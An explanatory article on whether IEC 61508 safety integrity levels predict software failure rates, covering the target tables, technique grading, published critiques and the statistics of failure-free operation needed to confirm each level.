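# Do safety integrity levels predict failure rates? The evidence, and what it means for graded AI safeguards

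## What a safety integrity level states and what it requires

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on an electrical or programmable system working correctly, such as one that closes a valve when pressure rises or stops a press when a guard opens. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it in seven parts, and committees for particular industries base their own standards on it. Its best-known feature is the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4. Each grade sets a range of tolerable failure rates and requirements for how engineers design, check and document the system.

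People often infer a system's failure rate from evidence that its developers met the SIL requirements. In an invented but ordinary example, a manufacturer submits a dossier for a machine controller with 20,000 lines of code (20 KLOC). The dossier includes plans, reviews, coding rules, test records and a certificate to show that the team followed the SIL 3 requirements. From this, the manufacturer concludes that the controller fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours, a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. That figure comes from a table in the standard. Nobody has observed a unit for that long, since ten million hours is about 1,140 years.

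### The target figures

A SIL applies to a safety function, which is the whole chain from sensor through logic to valve or motor. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes how developers who follow IEC 61508 analyse the hazards, define safety functions that reduce the risk, and give each function a SIL. The SIL is therefore a target that developers set before they write any code.

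Part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets the targets in two tables. One covers functions in low demand mode, such as an emergency shutdown valve, which are needed no more than about once a year. It uses the pfd, the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. The other covers functions in frequent or continuous use, such as a guard interlock that acts on every cycle of a press. It uses the pfh, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it disables or defeats the safety function, so a false alarm that stops the press does not count.

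| SIL | pfd (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | pfh (high demand or continuous) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of the pfd. The factor of 10,000 between the pfd and pfh columns is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). For example, a SIL 3 function with a pfd of 10⁻³ and one demand a year would fail when needed about once in a thousand years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ times per hour. The two measures are easy to mix up. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ*, a vendor's page, lists the pfd bands under the heading "per hour". A buyer who took that heading literally would accept a SIL 3 controller with an hourly failure rate 10,000 times the standard's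 limit.

In a draft of Part 6, IEC (1997) also set the lowest failure rate anyone may claim for a single safety-related system at 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lower limits of SIL 4.

The dossier's figure is the upper limit of the SIL 3 band for continuous use. At that rate, 1,000 controllers running continuously would have one dangerous failure about every 14 months.

### Faults, failures and what the numbers cover

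A fault, or defect, is a mistake in the software or design that can cause a failure when something triggers it. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its users require of it. If a programmer types "greater than" where the controller needs "greater than or equal to", the fault exists from that moment, but the failure happens only when a sensor reads exactly the limit value, which may be years later.

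Failures are either random or systematic. Random hardware failures result from physical degradation, as when a relay contact welds shut or a memory cell dies. Engineers can't predict when a particular part will fail, but they can estimate the failure rate across a large population of the same part. Systematic failures result from mistakes in specification or design, and they recur whenever their trigger recurs. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, the trigger can be a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, wrong or missing sensor readings, or bad data entry by operators.

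Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Duplicating the hardware does not protect against these failures if both channels run the same program. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* points out that both would show the same faulty behaviour. When several redundant channels fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common cause failure.

Two more quantities matter for software. Defect density is the number of known or estimated faults per thousand lines of code, and it means something only together with a rule for what counts as a fault and a period over which people looked. The operational profile is the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that the controller has a density of 0.5 faults per KLOC. It then contains ten faults. If all ten can cause dangerous failures, and rᵢ is the hourly rate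 at which normal use triggers fault i, the software's share of the pfh is roughly

pfh (software) ≈ r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀

Ten faults that each cause a failure once in 200 million hours give a total failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is inside the SIL 3 band. A single fault that causes a failure once in a thousand hours gives a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, a hundred times the highest rate in the table. The same program has a different failure rate in a plant with a different operational profile.

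By definition, the SIL 3 figure should include failures caused by software. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period, and this definition does not exclude programming errors. But in a 2005 text on the standard's first edition, which an automation firm reposts as Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* (2025), IEC wrote that engineers can generally show numerically that they have met the target only for random hardware failures. For systematic failures, particularly those in software, assessors generally have to judge the precautions qualitatively.

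The same text explains that "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software developed using techniques appropriate to the systematic failure requirements of one specific safety function at SIL 3. Software has no level on its own. IEC still recommends the target tables as a "valuable framework" for comparing degrees of systematic integrity, although the tables are numerical and the standard gives no general way to measure systematic integrity.

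Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, writes that IEC 61508 deliberately omits probabilities of systematic failure, in hardware designs as well as in software. Rajaram (2020), writing for Texas Instruments, explains that chip manufacturers also leave systematic failures out when they calculate random hardware failure metrics, and manage them through rigorous development processes.

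The 1997 draft of Part 6 is divided the same way. Annex B calculates failure probabilities for various arrangements of channels, and Annex D estimates common cause failures, but only those related to hardware. For software, Annex E gives worked examples that apply the technique tables at SIL 2 and SIL 3. The manufacturer in the dossier could therefore correctly calculate a pfh of 4 × 10⁻⁸ while counting only failures of processors, relays and memory.

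### What developers must do to reach a level

PR electronics' *SIL Part 3*, a guide from a maker of certified devices, lists three conditions for achieving a SIL: random hardware integrity, architectural constraints and systematic capability. Random hardware integrity is the calculated pfd or pfh. Architectural constraints set a minimum level of redundancy, whatever the calculated value. Systematic capability (SC) grades confidence that an element's design is good enough for a given SIL, from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade has no unit and is not based on a failure rate. A component normally needs a grade of at least SC 3 to be used in a SIL 3 function.

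Designers have one way around the limit set by the weakest component. According to Microchip's *Rationale*, two sufficiently independent elements of the same grade may together count as one grade higher, so two SC 2 elements can support a SIL 3 function. Developers may use this step only once for an element. One SIL corresponds to a factor of ten in the target tables, and designers gain it here by arguing that the elements are independent, without measuring a failure rate.

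An element's systematic capability depends mainly on the techniques its developers used. Part 3 of the standard (IEC, 2010) lists techniques by phase of work, starting with software requirements and architecture. For each level of capability required, it marks a technique as highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation either way, or not recommended (NR). In the table on software requirements, semi-formal methods, such as state diagrams with a fixed notation, are marked R at SIL 1 and 2 and HR at SIL 3 and 4. Formal methods, which express requirements in mathematics so that engineers can prove things about them, have no recommendation at SIL 1, an R at SIL 2 and 3, and an HR at SIL 4.

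A "highly recommended" technique is not compulsory. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* explains, for the comparable hardware tables in Part 2, that developers may skip a highly recommended technique if they record the reason. The team behind the dossier could leave out formal methods without recording a reason, because these are only recommended (R) at SIL 3.

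The standard grades the independence of assessors with the same marks. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for people who assess software against Part 3, reproduces this scale:

| Who carries out the assessment | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent person | HR | HR1 | NR | NR |
| Independent department | – | HR2 | HR1 | NR |
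| Independent organisation | – | – | HR2 | HR |

Where a column has both HR1 and HR2, only one applies, depending on the project. The SIL 3 controller needs a separate department or an outside organisation, unless the manufacturer explains in writing why it chose a lone colleague from outside the project.

Two teams can tick the same technique and do very different amounts of work, and Part 3 has an informal scale for that as well, in its Annex C. The 61508 Association quotes it in full:

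- R1 means no objective acceptance criteria, or limited ones, as in black-box testing guided by judgement.
- R2 means objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as tests with a coverage metric.
- R3 means systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as formal proof.

Annex C suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 "where available" for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4. (These labels are unrelated to the R for "recommended".) The annex is informative, so a developer can comply with the standard without following it.

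Earlier versions of the Association's assessment templates stopped at SIL 2. The current ones extend to SIL 3 only under certain conditions, including independent oversight of the assessing body and, wherever possible, arguments from confidence in use, meaning experience with the software in operation. The certificate in the dossier cannot come from IEC, which leaves attesting conformity to independent certification bodies.

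Ladkin says that in practice, the more of the listed techniques a team has used, the higher the capability it can claim. He considers the general idea "sort of right" but is sceptical of its check-box form. The tables give no figure for how many faults any technique prevents or finds.

### How other standards grade rigour

The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels, from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, up to A, where a failure would cause multiple deaths. A system safety assessment outside the standard assigns the level, and the developers then plan a process that meets that level's objectives. DO-178C gives no failure rate for software at any level, and it warns safety engineers against deriving one from the level.

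ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D. Developers assign them based on the severity and likelihood of harm and how much control a driver would still have over the vehicle. The standard's tables of software techniques work much like those of IEC 61508, marking each technique as neutral, recommended or highly recommended. Rajaram notes that ISO 26262's quantitative metrics apply to random hardware failures.

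EN 50716 has replaced EN 50128, the software standard that railway engineers used for years. Both grade software techniques by SIL and add a stronger mark, "mandatory". The numerical targets are in the standards for the whole system. IEC 62278-2, for example, covers random failures and the systematic aspect in separate clauses, followed by a clause on balancing the requirements for both, and then the SIL table.

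In all four traditions, a higher grade requires more rigorous software development, but none of them provides a way to calculate a failure rate from that rigour. IEC 61508 and the railway standards come closest to implying one, because they use the same label for the numerical band and the column of techniques.

According to Graydon, such a label can specify how much confidence the system needs, specify how much a component needs, or indicate how much the evidence justifies. The dossier starts with the first meaning and ends with the third.

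### Where the levels came from, and the third edition

IEC 61508 has its origins in Britain, where the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published guidelines in 1987 on programmable electronic systems in safety-related applications. Plants were replacing relays and hard-wired logic with computers, and inspectors needed a way to judge equipment whose worst faults might be in the software. The guidelines combined reliability analysis for the hardware with checklists for software quality.

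By 1993 the IEC had a draft on the subject, numbered 1508. The 1997 drafts already linked numerical targets to the safety integrity levels and included tables of software techniques. The first edition of Part 3 appeared in 1998 and the second in 2010.

The second edition is still in force in late 2026, but a new edition is close. On 1 June 2026, IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 for approval. IEC (2026) still lists that part as in development and gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

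One change announced for the third edition is directly relevant to the dossier. It clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element achieves. This change appears in the lists of changes for Parts 1 and 3 and in the draft of Part 2 that IEC (2025) circulated for voting. That draft also adds requirements on common cause failures. IEC (2026) announces that Part 1 clarifies its scope on artificial intelligence, human factors and security, and limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis. None of the lists includes a method for deriving a failure rate from the techniques.

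### From the level to the rate

Most of what the dossier contains is process evidence, which concerns how people made a system. Its conclusion is about the finished controller, and for that an assessor would ordinarily want product evidence, such as test results or a record of service. To reach the conclusion from the process alone, the manufacturer needs three links to hold:

1. **The techniques leave fewer faults.** Teams that do what Part 3 asks at SIL 3 must deliver code with fewer faults than teams that do less.
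2. **Fewer faults mean fewer dangerous failures.** The faults that the techniques remove must include those that the controller's operational profile would trigger and that would defeat the safety function.
3. **The resulting rate falls in the stated band.** An improvement over SIL 2 is not enough. The software's dangerous failures and the hardware's must together come to fewer than one in ten million hours.

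## Why critics say the link between level and failure rate lacks a basis

The manufacturer's three links would need evidence even if everyone used the term "SIL" the same way. But people use it in several ways, and much of the published criticism is about how easily they slip from one meaning to another.

### Three readings of "SIL 3 software"

Someone who calls the controller's program "SIL 3 software" may mean that it serves a safety function whose dangerous failure rate must stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a target that analysts set before anyone writes the code. The speaker may instead mean that the programmers used the methods in the SIL 3 column of Part 3. Or the speaker may be predicting that the finished program will cause a dangerous failure less than once in ten million hours.

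*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces how these meanings came together. HSE introduced a level of safety integrity in its guidelines as an alternative to a number, because people thought software failures could not be treated probabilistically. The level already described how well the function had to avoid systematic failures and also labelled a set of development methods. IEC 61508 later added numerical bands to the same scale, so readers could infer that SIL 3 methods produce software that fails at SIL 3 rates.

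The dossier shows how a requirement comes to be read as a measurement. Analysts decide that a guard interlock needs SIL 3. The programmers follow the SIL 3 column, an assessor confirms that they did, and the certificate has "SIL 3" on it. The buyer then looks up SIL 3 in the table of rates and reads off 10⁻⁷ per hour. Every document is accurate, but the buyer's figure is only the analysts' original requirement, and nobody has measured the interlock's failure rate. In a slide from the lecture *Safety Integrity Levels*, Johnson calls this a "circular argument". Engineers use a recommended process because they can't measure the software's failure rate, but they would then have to measure whether the process worked.

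Everyday usage makes it easier to confuse the target a SIL sets with the performance a system achieves. O'Sullivan, in *Safety integrity levels*, gives "This PLC CPU is rated SIL3" as an example of convenient shorthand (a PLC is an industrial control computer). Chemical Engineering's *Avoiding SIL Misconceptions* describes a SIL both as a measure of the risk reduction a plant requires and as a way to represent the reduction achieved. IEC (2022), in its own slides, describes a SIL only as a target.

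In an early warning, *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), the safety consultant Felix Redmill reports a false argument that the engineers Hamilton and Rees had identified. It holds that a developer who was required to build a SIL X system and followed the SIL X process has therefore developed a SIL X system. Their corrected version concludes only that the developer followed the process, generated the evidence appropriate to the level, and had an assessment confirm it. Redmill adds that this evidence usually cannot show that the system meets its target, though it increases confidence in the software. He also describes the reverse mistake, in which suppliers calculate or estimate a failure rate and then claim the SIL without reference to the process. The manufacturer would make that mistake if it relied on its hardware-only pfh of 4 × 10⁻⁸.

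The usual reply is that IEC 61508 contains no such prediction. According to *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* (Ladkin 2010), many members of the national committees believe that Part 3 does not require developers to achieve or demonstrate a particular software SIL, mainly because nobody can confirm such low failure rates by testing afterwards. On this reading, the committees never promised a failure rate, but a manufacturer's certificate of compliance with Part 3 is evidence only of the methods used, not of the software's failure rate.

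Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, notes that a risk-based approach needs an acceptable dangerous failure rate for each part of the system, and that some people would call it incoherent for the standard to omit one for software.

Redmill reports that the committees behind such standards wanted numbers anyway, because numbers give different industries a common reference point and better testing might one day make them measurable. Those are good reasons for keeping a numerical target, but other committees did without one. A 1994 guideline for vehicle software paired its levels with phrases such as "remote" and "extremely improbable", because the committee recognised that nobody could measure low software failure rates with confidence. A 1996 British defence standard used the level to cap what developers could claim. Even at SIL 4, they could claim nothing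 better than "remote" for a single function, however reliable they thought it was.

The clarification announced for the third edition of IEC 61508 separates the target failure rate from the safety integrity level. This should make it a little harder to mistake the level for a predicted failure rate, but it does not provide a basis for predicting failure rates from the level.

### Requirements that nobody can tie to an outcome

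If the technique tables predict failure rates, it should be possible to check that they do. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, surveyed the field and came across more than 250 software engineering standards. They counted a standard as effective if using it properly improves the resulting software at an acceptable cost, and they found no evidence that any of the standards was effective. They were more concerned that the standards were generally written in a way that made their effectiveness impossible to test.

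To show what they meant, they compared a defence software standard with the British standard for pushchairs. They sorted the requirements by whether each concerned the process, the resources (such as staff and tools) or the product. They divided product properties into internal ones, which an inspector can check by examining the product itself, and external ones, such as safety and reliability, which depend on how people use it.

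| Type of requirement | BS 4792 (pushchairs) | Def Stan 00-55 (defence software) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | 0 | 88 |
| Resource | 0 | 13 |
| Product, internal | 17 | 14 |
| Product, external | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 115 |

An inspector can check all 28 pushchair requirements objectively, and a pushchair that meets them has passed safety tests. The software standard has no comparable tests. Fenton and Neil worked through the 1996 draft of IEC 61508, then numbered 1508, and found a similar balance of requirements, though with more on resources. Under one clause in the draft, source code "shall be readable, understandable, and testable", so an assessor can only give an opinion on whether it complies. They show how to rewrite such a clause, for example by setting a minimum ratio of comments to code and a limit of 1,000 lines per module, which a simple tool could check. But they accept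 that an objective check of conformity is not evidence that conforming software is fit for its purpose.

They also criticise the recommendations themselves. The draft prefers that an outside organisation carry out validation at SIL 4, which makes sense only if that organisation improves the chance of reaching SIL 4. Each "HR" (highly recommended) in the tables is therefore an implicit prediction, but it has no stated probability. The assessor has to combine dozens of these predictions mentally, along with the novelty and complexity of the system.

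The pushchair comparison is a little unfair, because a committee that deals with one familiar object can specify a test for it, whereas IEC 61508 covers valves, presses and trains. Fenton and Neil themselves compare a general software standard to a single standard for all "transportation systems". They would prefer separate standards for each type of product, but accept that novel systems will still need process requirements. They were also reading a draft, so later committees may have improved individual clauses. They report that nobody had shown how much following a whole standard achieves, but this is no reason to think that reviews and static analysis fail to remove faults.

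### What a technique entry leaves open

Ladkin complains that the techniques a developer can tick in the published tables differ greatly in how specific they are. A reliability block diagram, for example, is a particular calculation that derives a system's reliability from that of its components, assuming they fail independently. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques for writing specifications, checking designs, generating tests and proving properties of code.

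In an example from his 2011 paper, a company writes its requirements and design in formal logic and gives them to a summer intern, who uses a theorem prover to show that the design meets the requirements. The company has used formal methods in a literal sense, but the intern may have misread the requirements or misused the prover, or the design in the product may differ from the one she checked.

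This also makes the tables harder to test. An investigator who groups projects by technique would put the intern's employer together with a firm of specialists, and any average for "formal methods" would mix the two. Part 3's informal scale of rigour reduces the problem, but developers do not have to follow it. Ladkin proposes replacing the single entry with 26 specific tasks, such as automated proof that the source code is free of certain run-time errors. Developers would then name the tasks they had done, the tools they had used and, as product evidence, the software properties they had established.

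Some companies measure the results of their methods. Ladkin's 2010 paper mentions Praxis, a British firm that recorded the quality of its code over decades and can demonstrate an improvement. But he attributes such results to a specific corporate culture and continuity of staff as well as to the methods, and Part 3 has no requirements on culture. He knew of no reliable metrics for software at SIL 1 or higher that depended on the methods alone. In an opinion piece, *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), he advised developers to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate, even when they have used rigorous mathematical methods.

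### What expert consensus can support

A defender of the tables can reply that they contain the agreed judgement of experienced engineers. Ladkin acknowledges that one could call IEC 61508 "a triumph of consensus-building" in a fractious discipline, but writes that one could equally say it shows the disadvantages of standardising through consensus when there is little of it. Redmill says the processes assigned to each level result from "value judgements" about what would support a reasonable claim.

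Specialists' judgements about which techniques are more rigorous deserve some weight. If most specialists think that a team should add static analysis before it takes on more dangerous work, a manufacturer needs a good reason to ignore them. But their agreement only ranks the techniques. It doesn't show that software built to one level fails a tenth as often as software built to the level below. The specialists could put the sets of techniques for the four levels in the right order without knowing whether software built with the SIL 3 set fails once in ten million hours or once in ten thousand.

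Experience would not readily correct them either. An engineer following ten controllers in the field, each with software that fails dangerously at 10⁻⁶ per hour (ten times the SIL 3 limit), would wait about 11 years on average for the first dangerous failure. Someone with good records from thousands of units could detect such a rate sooner, but the tables come with no such records.

The experts have also disagreed. Def Stan 00-55 required formal methods, while the 1996 draft of IEC 61508 highly recommended them only at SIL 4. Fenton and Neil point out that these standards cannot all be equally effective. Ladkin reports some consensus among internationally recognised experts on critical software that merely following the tables in Annex A has no demonstrable correlation with the quality of the result. That is one participant's account of his colleagues' views, so it deserves the same caution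 as the consensus behind the tables.

### Does the link hold on average?

*Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (McDermid, 2001) discusses how far it is possible to find evidence that risk varies with the level. This is a more modest question than whether software at each level meets its failure-rate band, and it comes first, because SIL 3 software cannot be ten times safer than SIL 2 software if it is no safer at all. Yet Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers justify their software mainly by pointing to the standards, with test results and similar evidence in support.

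Bishop finds "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the target failure rate. Anyone who tried to establish the link could at best show that it holds on average. He calls it an abuse of the standard to treat compliance as sufficient for claiming the failure-rate band.

Even if SIL 3 software met its target on average, a buyer could not infer the failure rate of a particular design from that average. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 manufacturers each develop a controller with the SIL 3 techniques. In 95 designs the software never fails dangerously, and in the other five it does so at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The average is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the SIL 3 band, although five designs exceed the limit by a factor of ten. All 100 have the same certificate. A factory that installs 1,000 copies of one design does not get the average rate, because every copy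 contains the same faults. If it chose one of the five, it can expect a dangerous failure about every six weeks across the 1,000 copies.

Such an average would still be valuable. A buyer with no other information could use it as a starting estimate, and a regulator responsible for all 100 designs might care about little else. The more damaging part of Bishop's objection is therefore that nobody has established the average. The example works only because it uses made-up failure rates for a whole population of designs.

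He also doubts that one set of techniques could produce one failure rate because programs differ in size, and the number of faults tends to grow in proportion to the amount of code. By his figures, good commercial practice can achieve about 3 faults per thousand lines of code (KLOC), so the same methods might leave 3 faults in a program of 1,000 lines and 3,000 in one of a million. The manufacturer's 20 KLOC would contain about 60. Failure rates need not rise in proportion, since much of the extra code may seldom run, but it would be a strange coincidence if they did not change at all.

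Bishop's remedy is a separate software level, defined by the number or probability of dangerous faults that remain. He would use a worst-case formula to convert this into a failure rate. Each step up would have to reduce the density of dangerous faults tenfold, and he admits that it is not easy to determine how much reduction developers achieve in practice. He would also start the software bands at 10⁻³ failures per hour instead of 10⁻⁵. Ladkin's 2010 proposals start at the same point, so that developers could demonstrate the lower levels by testing.

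### Choosing techniques by the faults they find

In *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward object to the way the standard's tables add techniques as the level rises. Each technique finds particular classes of fault. A team that skips a technique such as formal proof at a low level misses the faults that only this technique would find, and the standard doesn't explain why those faults matter less at that level.

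They propose to start from the faults. A "fault spanning set" is a set of techniques that could, between them, detect every fault in the system. They suggest three approximations: static analysis combined with formal methods, testing that exercises nearly all of the code, and statistical testing with inputs drawn from the operational profile. SIL 2 would require one set, SIL 3 two independent sets, and SIL 4 all three. Developers would look for every class of fault at each of these levels, and the higher levels would add redundancy in the search. (Hennell's company, LDRA, sells software testing tools, so he had a commercial interest in more verification.)

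The cost of verification partly addresses this criticism. A SIL 1 function needs less risk reduction, so a developer may reasonably spend less on verifying it. That justifies grading the effort by level, but it doesn't support the specific failure rates assigned to each level.

The new scheme from Hennell and colleagues does not link levels to failure rates either. They suggest that if each of three independent sets of techniques reduced the probability of failure to 10⁻², the combination would give 10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. They concede that the individual values would be very difficult to estimate and that the extent of the independence is an open issue. A misunderstood requirement could defeat all three sets, because the engineers would check the program against the same wrong description. If such a misunderstanding had a one in a thousand chance of causing the failure, the combined probability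 could not fall below 10⁻³, however good the three sets were. Hennell and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that there is "still no clear relationship" between their levels and specific levels of reliability. Their scheme does tie each technique to the faults it is meant to find, which gives an assessor a reason for the technique that can be examined.

### The appeal to a good safety record

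Defenders of graded standards can also point to aviation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites nearly 30 years of service by software developed under DO-178B or its successor, DO-178C. In that time, investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner on a passenger flight to such software failing to implement its requirements. Daniels and Tudor conclude that meeting the objectives of these standards has been sufficient for certification. Hennell and colleagues think the reliability achieved under DO-178B is "possibly" close to what the equivalent SILs require, but they give no figures.

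A record like this is good evidence that the whole system of aviation safety works, including its designers, regulators, pilots and backup equipment. It also counts against the view that process standards are useless. But a total for all certified software cannot show whether level A software fails less often than level C software, which was McDermid's question. The total also leaves out cases where the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. A SIL 3 function has to avoid dangerous failures from such specification mistakes too.

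Daniels and Tudor would reject the manufacturer's inference in any case, and they quote DO-178C's warning against such inferences. They also argue that the usual statistical models assume the same probability of success on every run, which is seldom true of software that stores data from one run to the next. If they are right, the manufacturer could not use those models to support its claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour, even after a long period of trouble-free service.

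## How much failure-free operation would confirm a level

The manufacturer would not need an argument about techniques if it could run the controller for long enough without a dangerous failure.

### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose that dangerous failures follow a Poisson process. They then occur at a constant average rate λ, and a long quiet period makes the next failure neither more nor less likely. The probability that a controller runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), so at a high rate a long clean record would take a lot of luck. To find the highest rate still compatible with the record at a confidence level C, an assessor sets the probability of that luck at 1 − C and solves for λ:

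e^(−λT) = 1 − C

λ = −ln(1 − C) / T

T hours without a failure support a failure rate below 3/T per hour at 95% confidence, since −ln(0.05) is about 3. At 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/T.

For functions that act on demand, the corresponding model is a Bernoulli process, in which every demand has the same probability p of failure, whatever happened before. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this gives almost the same bounds, 3/n and 4.6/n.

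*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies these bounds to the upper limit of each SIL band. The last column here converts its 95% figures into years of continuous operation by a single unit.

| SIL | pfd limit | Failure-free demands, 95% | 99% | pfh limit | Failure-free hours, 95% | 99% | Years for one unit, 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
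| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from Annex D, an informative annex in Part 7 of IEC 61508. Its figures are generally ten times those based on the upper limit of each band, because it uses the lower limit. For SIL 3 at 95% confidence, it gives 300 million hours. An assessor told that a product has "enough hours for SIL 3" should check which limit the manufacturer used.

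A thousand controllers running at once would complete the 30 million hours needed for SIL 3 in about 3.4 years. But a product that only just meets the SIL 3 limit has a 5% chance of completing those hours without a dangerous failure. Even a product with a rate ten times lower, 10⁻⁸ per hour, would fail at least once in about a quarter of such trials.

If one failure occurs and the software is left unchanged, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the manufacturer needs a total of about 47 million hours with only that one failure. In practice the engineers will want to correct the fault, and the count then starts again because the earlier hours were run on a different program.

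### Why the higher levels rest on indirect evidence

Developers can confirm modest targets by testing. In a 2020 post to a system safety mailing list, Martyn Thomas calculates that showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours takes about 200 days of testing. He adds that testing quickly gets harder for targets of one failure in 10,000 hours or stricter.

Functions that act on demand are easier still to confirm, because engineers can simulate the demands instead of waiting for them. If each simulated demand takes ten minutes, the 3,000 demands for SIL 3 take about three weeks. The software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that statistical testing eventually showed with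 high confidence that the system met this target. The target could be that modest because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system.

Strict targets for continuous functions can take too long to confirm by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers with one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is where SIL 3 begins for continuous use.

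They also looked for ways to shorten the wait, such as a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the failures that testers find and correct. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

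Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and let the system take a majority vote. If each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together at a rate of roughly 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if the true rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour, testers would probably see none in a hundred years and could easily conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

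Butler and Finelli conclude that developers must either accept less demanding targets or give up measuring whether they have met them, and they find neither option very appealing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that even a combination of testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice would fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

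Other writers have since credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on how low a failure probability anyone can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they reject this, arguing that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can carry out. They accept that cheap computing now makes very long tests on emulators feasible, but the main doubt then is whether the test equipment is sound and detects every wrong output.

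A manufacturer that wants to sell a new SIL 3 controller for continuous use can't wait for tens of millions of hours of operation, so its case before the product enters service has to rest mostly on indirect evidence, such as the techniques, reviews and analyses in the dossier. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good practice aims to avoid and remove faults, so this evidence bears on the probability that the software has no faults at all, not on its failure rate. An assessor who is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults still doesn't know how often it would fail if it had one. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 had not agreed on what a SIL shows about the dependability developers achieve.

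### When an assessor may use the formula

Even an adequate number of hours may not be enough. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times the figure in the table. They say that simply plugging in such numbers generally won't work, because the formula holds only under these conditions:

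- The distribution of inputs in the new use is identical to the distribution in the record.
- The people who kept the record detected every failure.
- The probability of failure stays constant, which in practice means that nobody changes the software.
- Each run starts from the same internal state, so nothing left over from one run affects the next.
- No unnoticed feature of the environment affects the software.

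They illustrate the condition on inputs with a maintenance mode. Some programs switch into such a mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs, and then stop performing their normal function. Suppose the controller has run for 30 million hours in plants where this combination never occurs, but a new customer's sensors produce it about once in 10,000 hours. The controller's failure rate at the new site is then at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times the SIL 3 limit, although the software and almost all of its inputs are the same.

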